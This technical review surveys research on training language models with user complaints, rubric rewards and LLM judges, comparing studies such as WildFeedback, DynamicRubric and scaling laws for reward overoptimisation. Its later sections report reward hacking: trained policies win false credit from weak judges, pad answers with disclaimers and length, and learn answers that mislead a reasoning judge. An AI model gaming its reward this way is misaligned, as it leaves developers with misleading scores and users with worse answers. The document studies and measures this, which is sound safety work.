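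GPT-4o detects complaints about as reliably as human annotators do, which is not very reliably. On 50 conversations, its dissatisfaction labels agreed with the annotators' final labels at a kappa of 0.50, and the annotators agreed with one another at 0.54. It found 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages, and 83.3% of its flags were correct. The company loses only a training pair when a complaint is missed, but a false flag trains the generator to avoid an answer that may have been fine.

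Requests for revision made up 50.4% of the reasons annotators gave for dissatisfaction, while factual errors made up 18.6% and style 7.0%. A request for revision doesn't necessarily mean the answer was bad. Someone who gets a good cover letter and then asks for a shorter one may only have worked out what they want after reading it. A generator trained on such pairs might write shorter letters for everyone.

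### How much the complaints helped

Shi and colleagues trained three small open models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them with DPO on the preference pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback with newly written answers, which GPT-4o ranked without user feedback. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

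| Generator | Writer of the answers | AlpacaEval 2, before | After UltraFeedback | After WildFeedback | Arena-Hard, before | After UltraFeedback | After WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4o | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Phi 3 | itself | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4o | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3 | itself | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
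| Qwen 2 | GPT-4o | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2 | itself | 28.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 36.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, training on UltraFeedback raised the win rate by an average of 8.0 points, and training on WildFeedback instead raised it by 1.8 points more. Most of the improvement over the starting models therefore doesn't depend on users' complaints. Qwen 2 trained on GPT-4o's answers did slightly worse with WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback, both on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench (7.60 against 7.66), although Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently did better. When trained on its own answers, Qwen 2 had the largest gain from WildFeedback.

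Even the extra 1.8 points may not come from the complaints, because WildFeedback's prompts are real conversations that average 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's average 159. A fairer control would use the same conversations and have GPT-4o write the better answers without seeing the complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi ran that control on WildChat data and found that complaints helped on short questions but hurt on detailed requests.

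Shi and colleagues also built a test from 540 requests by users whose conversations were not in the training data. They chose requests that reflected typical preferences so that unusual tastes would not skew the result. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. When GPT-4o judged the responses with the user's preferences as a checklist, the win rate rose to 50.8%.

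The checklist makes the test more relevant to the user but less independent. GPT-4o summarised the users' wishes in the same way for the training data and the test, wrote many of the preferred answers and then chose the winner. If it misreads a common complaint, such as by treating a request for a shorter answer as one for a simpler answer, the trained model is rewarded for repeating the mistake. People who used the same checklists agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 57% of cases and with one another in 63%, but no user tried the retrained models.

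Researchers tried training generators on predicted reactions before today's assistants existed. In *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017) started with a generator of small landscape pictures. They trained a network to predict how often people would react well to a picture, then adjusted the generator to raise that prediction. They estimated that they could show users 1,000 pictures 1,000 times each, but their experiments used only simulated users, whose reactions followed a formula.

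Some of those formulas rewarded particular colours. When one rewarded red on the left and green on the right, the generator seems mainly to have removed blue from the whole picture. Its pictures also became less varied. A second round with fresh simulated reactions brought smaller gains on simple targets and worsened many results on complex ones. Lampinen and colleagues had no readable criteria to inspect, and for the complex targets they could not tell whether the pictures had improved or merely scored higher on the formula.

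### Rubric scores as rewards

GRPO requires only a score for each answer the policy writes, not an example of a better answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.

One study compared a weighted sum of the criteria (*explicit aggregation*) with a single rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that reads the whole rubric (*implicit aggregation*). Implicit aggregation did best overall, although it is less transparent.

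In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric results in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
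| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The fairest comparisons are between methods with the same information. A rubric improves the score from 23.9 to 32.0 without reference answers, and from 31.7 to 35.9 with them. The rubric's advantage is therefore about half as large when the judge can see a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the rating with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

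HealthBench also favours models trained on rubrics, because it grades answers with rubrics itself. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. The results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, are less open to this objection because answers are graded against a key. The best rubric method beat training on the judge's rating by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

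Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, for all questions, and it did worse than rubrics written for each question. If a company has learned ten general criteria with a method like SPUR, they may therefore be too vague to train on, even if they work for counting bad conversations. WildFeedback partly avoids this problem by turning each complaint into preferences about one specific answer.

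Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, extracted a checklist from each instruction. A judge scored answers against it, aided by small programs for items that code can check. They used the results to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only their method, among those they compared, improved the model on all five benchmarks, including a 3-point gain on Arena-Hard. These checklists cover what the user asked for, so they may miss needs that users express only when they complain about an answer.

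### Keeping the judge from giving false credit

Programs can take over more of the judge's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about pictures. If a criterion has a definite correct value, a language model only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. In the router case, the language model would extract "the orange light" and a program would look it up in the manual. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. It isn't given the picture either, because it might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the policy never wrote.

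For criteria that code can't check, a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Yu and colleagues mark each criterion as essential or additional. The whole reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Yu and colleagues also stretch scores that lie close together. If three answers score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 on a criterion and all pass its threshold, the scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. GRPO's own rescaling would have the same effect if this were the only criterion, but in a sum of several criteria the stretched scores count for more.

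The baseline was reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct final answer. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks for models trained on three public datasets. The starting model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubric adds 0.8 to 1.7 points over a plain correctness check. These gains are small enough for the choice of checkpoint to matter. Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each model every 100 steps for 1,000 steps, then reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. This inflates the scores of both methods, especially where scores fluctuate most.

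Their audit of the judge may be more useful to other developers. They created 1,000 bad answers, including some that never commit to a final answer and some written to exploit the judge. The table shows how often four versions of the judge wrongly gave credit, and how accurate each version was on ordinary answers.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy, ordinary answers (%) | False credit, no final answer (%) | False credit, adversarial answers (%) |
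|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Judge also sees the picture | 94.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| Judge also sees the correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| No checking by code | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

The four versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, with the one without code slightly ahead. They differ mainly on the kinds of answer that training might produce and reinforce. Even the full method gives false credit to more than one in six adversarial answers, so a company that checks its judge only on typical answers could badly overestimate how safe it is to train a model with that judge.

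### Writing the rubric after seeing the answers

Broad criteria stop affecting GRPO's updates once the policy improves enough that all its answers meet them. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat, addresses this with a rubric for each group of answers. One model reads the question and all the answers, then writes weighted criteria that distinguish the answers from each other. A fixed judge then checks every answer against those criteria.

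Reinforcement learning also trains the model that writes the rubrics. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns

v × (1 − v),

and the rubric earns the weighted average over its criteria. With eight answers, a criterion that four of them meet earns 0.25, one that seven meet earns 0.11 and one that all eight meet earns nothing. This alone would reward any difference, good or bad, since "names the right light" and "doesn't name the right light" earn the same. The rubric writer therefore gets a second reward, which is higher when its rubric gives the correct order to seven other answers whose ranking is known. It doesn't see those seven when it writes.

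The researchers used several sources of reward to train the same model, Qwen3-8B. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the results.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Skywork, a 27B reward model | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron, a 70B reward model | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
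| Rubrics written from the question alone by a 235B model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, with an 8B rubric writer | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

(27B stands for 27 billion parameters, and so on.)

Both kinds of rubric did better than either reward model, and DynamicRubric's lead is large. Nemotron picked the better answer more often than DynamicRubric on four of six tests of preference judgement, yet the model trained on its rewards scored below the starting model on two of the four benchmarks. An evaluator can thus be good at ranking existing answers and still be a poor source of rewards. Some of Nemotron's poor results may also come from training settings that suited the rubrics better.

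A developer can read DynamicRubric's criteria but can't approve them in advance, because the rubric writer produces new ones for each group of answers. If the assistant starts giving pointless advice, the developer can search the logs for criteria that rewarded it. But there is no fixed list to delete those criteria from, so the developer would have to change the ranked answers or the rubric writer's training.

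### Whether readability itself makes a difference

Rubrics beat opaque rewards in several of these experiments, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to readability. They may simply give finer scores. With a yes/no reward, a group of G answers teaches GRPO nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. If each succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and a group of eight, that is 0.43, so nearly half the groups are wasted.

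Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used this argument to design a reward at Vanguard, an investment company. They trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The explanations became four weighted criteria: the rewrite keeps the intent, keeps names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. The reward combines a judge's score on these criteria with a graded measure of how well the search worked.

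This reward distinguished between answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a yes/no reward. Recall@3, a standard measure of search quality, improved by up to 6% over training with sparse rewards. However, the reward also includes a search measure that is graded but unrelated to the experts' criteria. The comparison therefore supports fine-grained rewards more than readable ones, and a reward model without stated criteria also produces fine-grained scores. Bansal and colleagues focus on financial services but tested the method on a public set of general questions.

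Rubrics may also add information that the opaque reward lacks. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, reference answers account for part of the gain. In the DynamicRubric experiments, a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the fixed rubrics, so its knowledge may explain why they outperformed a 27-billion-parameter reward model. To isolate the effect of readability, a researcher could train one copy of a generator on a reward model and another on a rubric extracted from the same reward model, as ARGO does. If the two copies performed equally well, using readable criteria would not have reduced the generator's quality, and the developer would also be able to inspect them.

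Readable criteria are useful in practice mainly because people can change them. To test whether changing a criterion changes the assistant as intended, the router company would train two copies with the same data and settings, on rubrics that differ in one criterion. If it deletes "names the light or menu to look at", it should measure how often each copy names the light or menu, how each scores on the other criteria, and which copy users prefer. It would need several training runs with each rubric, because two runs with identical rubrics also produce somewhat different models.

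Published experiments usually change many criteria at once. Gunjal and colleagues replaced the physicians' rubrics with model-written ones, and the score rose by 1.1 points, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of any single criterion. Yang and colleagues tested criteria one at a time on sample answers, but their training experiments compared whole rubrics. Developers therefore have little evidence on whether deleting a criterion from a rubric removes the corresponding behaviour from the trained model. The behaviour could persist if another criterion rewards it indirectly. For example, an assistant may keep naming the light because this often helps it to "address every part of the request".

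### Removing style from inside the model

One study came closer to such an experiment by changing what the generator could learn, while leaving the reward alone. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature has a short description that a language model generated, such as "code comments" or "paragraph beginnings". Ferrao and colleagues froze the generator and trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken these features at one layer. If x is the layer's activity, the adapter changes it to

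x + Σ vᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and vᵢ is how far the adapter pushes it.

The adapter was trained on UltraFeedback pairs using a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. This was done for the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. A language model sorted the features into groups, including style (such as lists, punctuation and markup) and alignment (such as honesty, ethics and safety).

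In the smaller model, the adapter raised the share of style features among the active ones from 19% to about 50% and reduced the share of alignment features from 23% to about 13%. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's control over one group at a time. The training loss, which measures how poorly the model separates preferred from rejected answers, rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without control of the style features, but only to 2.63 without control of the alignment features. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67, respectively. The adapter therefore relied mostly on style features to fit the preference data.

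Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change the style features. The table compares them with the untrained models and the ordinary adapters. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test (%) | Untrained | Adapter | Adapter without style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, TruthfulQA | 55.8 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
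| 2B, GSM8K | 53.5 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 2B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 9B, TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 34.7 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

Blocking style features made the models somewhat more truthful and their open-ended answers less bad, but with every adapter, the models still scored far below the original models on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K. By contrast, when other researchers trained all the parameters of the 9B model on preferences, its GSM8K score stayed at 77.8. The adapter may therefore rely on style more than a normally trained model would, since it can act at only one layer. The sorting of features is also uncertain, because it agreed only moderately with human labels on some checks.

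The preference data still rewarded style just as much in the new runs, and Ferrao and colleagues removed only one way to earn that reward. Deleting a criterion from a rubric would remove the reward itself. The results are still a reason to check for style before concluding that a rubric improved the answers, because UltraFeedback is a common source of training pairs and many judges also score neat formatting higher.

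### What happened with real users

Shi et al., Gunjal et al. and Yu et al. measured their gains with language-model judges or answer keys. A higher score on an answer key can show that the model knows more, but not that its users are more satisfied.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* also reports a test on users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. WeChat's search function answers questions with a language model and handles tens of millions of requests a day. Its developers trained an 80-billion-parameter model with DynamicRubric and compared it with the previous production model in a randomised test. They report statistically significant increases in total search volume, time spent and the number of positive user behaviours. The new model now serves all the traffic.

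The developers withhold the figures for business reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains were large, or small but detectable in a huge sample. The measures are also ambiguous. People may search more because they trust the answers or because the first answer didn't settle the question. They may spend longer reading an answer because it is useful or because it is wordy. Positive behaviours are better evidence of satisfaction, but the developers report them as an absolute count, which can rise just because people search more. The developers don't mention complaints or repeated questions in their report of the test.

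The test also doesn't show that the rubrics caused the improvement. The old model was WeChat's existing production model, not a copy of the new one trained on the same data with a different reward, so other differences between the two models could have contributed. To isolate the effect of the rubrics, WeChat would need to give a third group of users a model trained from the same starting point and on the same prompts as the new one, but with an ordinary reward model. It could then compare how often users in each group complained, rephrased a question or gave up.

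## How the score rises while the output gets worse

A comparison with real users, like WeChat's, has to wait until a model is fit to release. During training, developers mostly watch the reward, which nearly always rises because the algorithm is designed to raise it. To learn whether the answers are also improving, they need scores from a reference judge. Researchers who have added one often see both scores rise for a while, but then the judge's score levels off or falls while the reward keeps rising.

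### The curve for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern for reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called the *gold reward*, as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a generator against each smaller model. The smaller model's score was the proxy, and they could check it against the gold reward as often as they liked.

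They measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy and need fitting separately for each method.

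The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 drafts. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million drafts. A company that picks the best of 8 would stop well short of the peak. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on divergence, which grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no drift penalty.

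Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold reward. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with the drift penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

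Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores still raises quality, but only half as fast as the score, because the other half of the increase is noise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from a different kind of noise or another type of error, such as the proxy misjudging the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

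*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks a decline. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons doubles log M from about 9 to 18, but raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The router company can't use this formula to decide when to stop, because a written rubric isn't fitted to comparisons and so has no M.

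### The same curve with rubrics

Using a rubric doesn't prevent the score from rising while the output gets worse. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, it tested the model on the hardest part of HealthBench, which was not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's score on the test climbed to 72%. The score from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps. In a science run, the decline was much steeper, from 67.5% to about 46%. Neither decline was visible in the reward on the training questions, which averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science over those last 200 steps.

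A reference judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but its scores shouldn't fall while the training judge's rise. A downturn in the reference score is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the size of the gap between the judges. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a gap of similar size, with a score of 0.564 from GPT-4o-mini and 0.271 from an independent judge. On its own, that gap could reflect either a worse policy or a stricter judge.

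Prompt and program search can go wrong in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search that echoed words the judge responded to, because this was an easier way to score than being precise.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) shows that even a reference judge can fail. The researchers trained small judges to imitate a stronger model, used them to supply rewards, and had the stronger model check the results. Judges that scored answers straight away produced the familiar rise and fall, and giving them rubrics written by the stronger model did not solve the problem. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the stronger model rated very highly. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned a kind of answer that misled the stronger model.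 The same kind of answer also misled the judge of a public benchmark.

### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

The two scores can diverge for two reasons. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) describes a study designed to separate these causes. Its six authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the method.

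Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each field had two policies, one trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, with all other settings the same. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

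On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Developers still use weak judges because strong judges cost more and a training run needs a great many verdicts.

Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how much of what the policy was learning was false credit. They tested it on 300 questions every 25 steps and looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the training judge had rejected at the last check and now accepted. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

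exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

Both sums run over every criterion of every test question. The criterion's weight is w, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 if not, and J is 1 if all three reference judges reject the credit and 0 if not. Suppose the router company's judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the reference judges all reject the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

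| Field | GPT-4o-mini, first check | GPT-4o-mini, end of training | GPT-OSS-120B, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the policy had not done. With the strong judge, this share showed no upward trend. Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with the weak judge, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

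The rise in the rate probably overstates how much the judging got worse. Once a policy has learned most of what it can from a rubric, few new credits are genuine, and chance changes in the judge's verdicts account for a larger share of them. The rate could therefore rise even if the number of false credits stayed constant. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference judges' own scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell only to 0.36 by step 450, so the policy kept most of its real gains on the rubric.

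HealthBench confirms the reversal with questions and rubrics from outside the study. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the gain, although their published scores work out at about 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. In the weak-judge run, the reward kept rising long after step 200 and gave no reason to stop there. (The study also proposes a warning sign that needs no reference judge, the self-internalisation gap.)

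Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds, because a credit counts as false only when all three reference judges reject it. This argument is convincing for GPT-4o-mini but less so for GPT-OSS-120B. When they compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B and the individual reference judges all had macro F1 scores of about 80, so when GPT-OSS-120B disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong.

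### How judges give too much credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and had a language model describe what had gone wrong in each. The errors fell into three kinds of similar size, illustrated here with the router assistant:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion is "names the orange light and explains what it means", and the judge passes an answer that only names it.
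- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The criterion is "warns that a factory reset erases the Wi-Fi password", and the judge passes an answer that only advises care with a reset.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion is "says to hold the reset button for ten seconds", and the judge passes an answer that mentions the reset button.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The policy seems to have produced more and more answers of the kind that judges already misread, rather than answers that exposed new weaknesses. This conclusion depends partly on the models that analysed the errors. GPT-5.4, one of the three reference judges, described the errors, and a smaller version of it sorted the descriptions.

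Fan and Yoon (2026) tested in *MetaRubric* whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy the criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. As a control, they deleted general remarks and kept the required content, and the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively.

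Because Fan and Yoon changed the answers, this is stronger evidence about the judges than a correlation would be. But the percentages don't measure how often judges fail on good answers, because some of the 1,000 answers may have lacked the required content even before the deletion. In one of their examples, a rubric requires the assistant to ask where a patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it full credit.

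One false credit can reverse an update in GRPO. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The first is below the average of 0.6, so training should make it less likely. If the judge wrongly gives it another 0.2, it scores 0.7 against an average of 0.65, and training makes it more likely. When Fan and Yoon trained policies with each of the two judges, the reward rose in both cases, while the score from three stronger judges fell.

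### Answers that meet the criteria and are still worse

A perfect judge would remove all of these errors, but it could still reward bad answers if the rubric were incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues gave 500 questions to the untrained model and to the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three reference judges then compared the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

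With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. A separate tally that leaves out ties gives about 86% and 82%. On 70% of the questions in that tally, the judges preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
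|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect, especially concision. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in all four main runs. Overall quality declined less when the training judge was strong. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and by 1.65 with the weak one.

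The rubrics may explain this. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions by what a judge has to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, while the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer whether or not the patient needs them.

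Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. A rubric writer can ask for the three main symptoms of a disease, but can hardly anticipate every false statement that might appear next to them. If no rule penalises length or mistakes, adding a paragraph with a small chance of meeting one more criterion can only raise the expected reward.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves an extreme version of this argument. In its model, several attributes contribute to quality and compete for limited resources, and the proxy rewards only some of them. If optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Real training usually stops well before that point, and even a one-sided rubric gives some weight to avoiding faults. The theorem still explains why a useful quality can decline even when no criterion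 rewards its absence.

The fall in factual correctness seems to have come mainly from answers making more claims, with individual claims about as reliable as before. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The judges' correctness scale counted errors, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same error rate. The finding doesn't show that the policy had lost medical knowledge, though a patient who acts on any one of the claims may still be worse off with the longer answer.

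The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, either. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That nearly describes the trained model's weakness. Many readers would agree with the instruction, but a judge with a more open prompt might have preferred the untrained model less often.

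On HealthBench questions, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points (from 4.64 to 4.41, rounded). Its answers also grew less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. However, the policy did not train on HealthBench, so the milder decline doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have prevented the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence on presence-based criteria is correlational. To show that the imbalance causes the decline, they would have to train the same model on rubrics with more weight on avoiding faults and see whether concision and correctness recover. They ran training only once for each combination of judge and field, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. All the judges were language models, and they may share biases that comparing them with each other would not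 reveal. No patients or other users rated the answers.

### Why the best-scoring answers matter most

A judge can be accurate on most answers and still mislead training, because optimisation concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this concentration. It measures an answer's true quality, r*, as the share of the original model's answers that the answer beats. It assumes that the judge's scores have the same overall distribution as r* but may put the answers in the wrong order.

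Training with a drift penalty of strength β makes an answer with score u more likely in proportion to e^(u/β). The average true quality after training is then

∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of the answers to which the judge gives score u. A smaller β means stronger optimisation, and the exponential term then gives almost all the weight to high scores. The table applies the formula to a judge that reverses the order of either the worst or the best tenth of answers and is right about all the others.

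| β | Trained model's answers that score in the top tenth | Quality, perfect judge | Quality, worst tenth reversed | Quality, best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The evaluator's mistakes in scoring the worst answers do no harm, because the trained model hardly ever writes such answers. Mistakes in scoring the best answers do little harm at first, but under strong optimisation they make quality fall even as the score approaches its maximum. In this simple case, quality follows the same shape of curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

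The loss in the table is small because the judge only confuses very good answers with one another. It would be far larger if the judge gave top scores to bad answers, such as a string of general remarks. The theory also assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, which no rubric can guarantee. It is best read as an argument for checking a judge on the answers it scores highest, because errors there can cause a large loss even when average accuracy is high.

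Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary rubrics were indeed weak there. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the questions alone, and they compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences between answers. For pairs of answers from a weak model, the rubrics picked the preferred answer 66.2% of the time. For pairs from a stronger model, they did so only 40.3% of the time. (Ties counted as errors, and good answers tie often because they meet most of the same criteria.)

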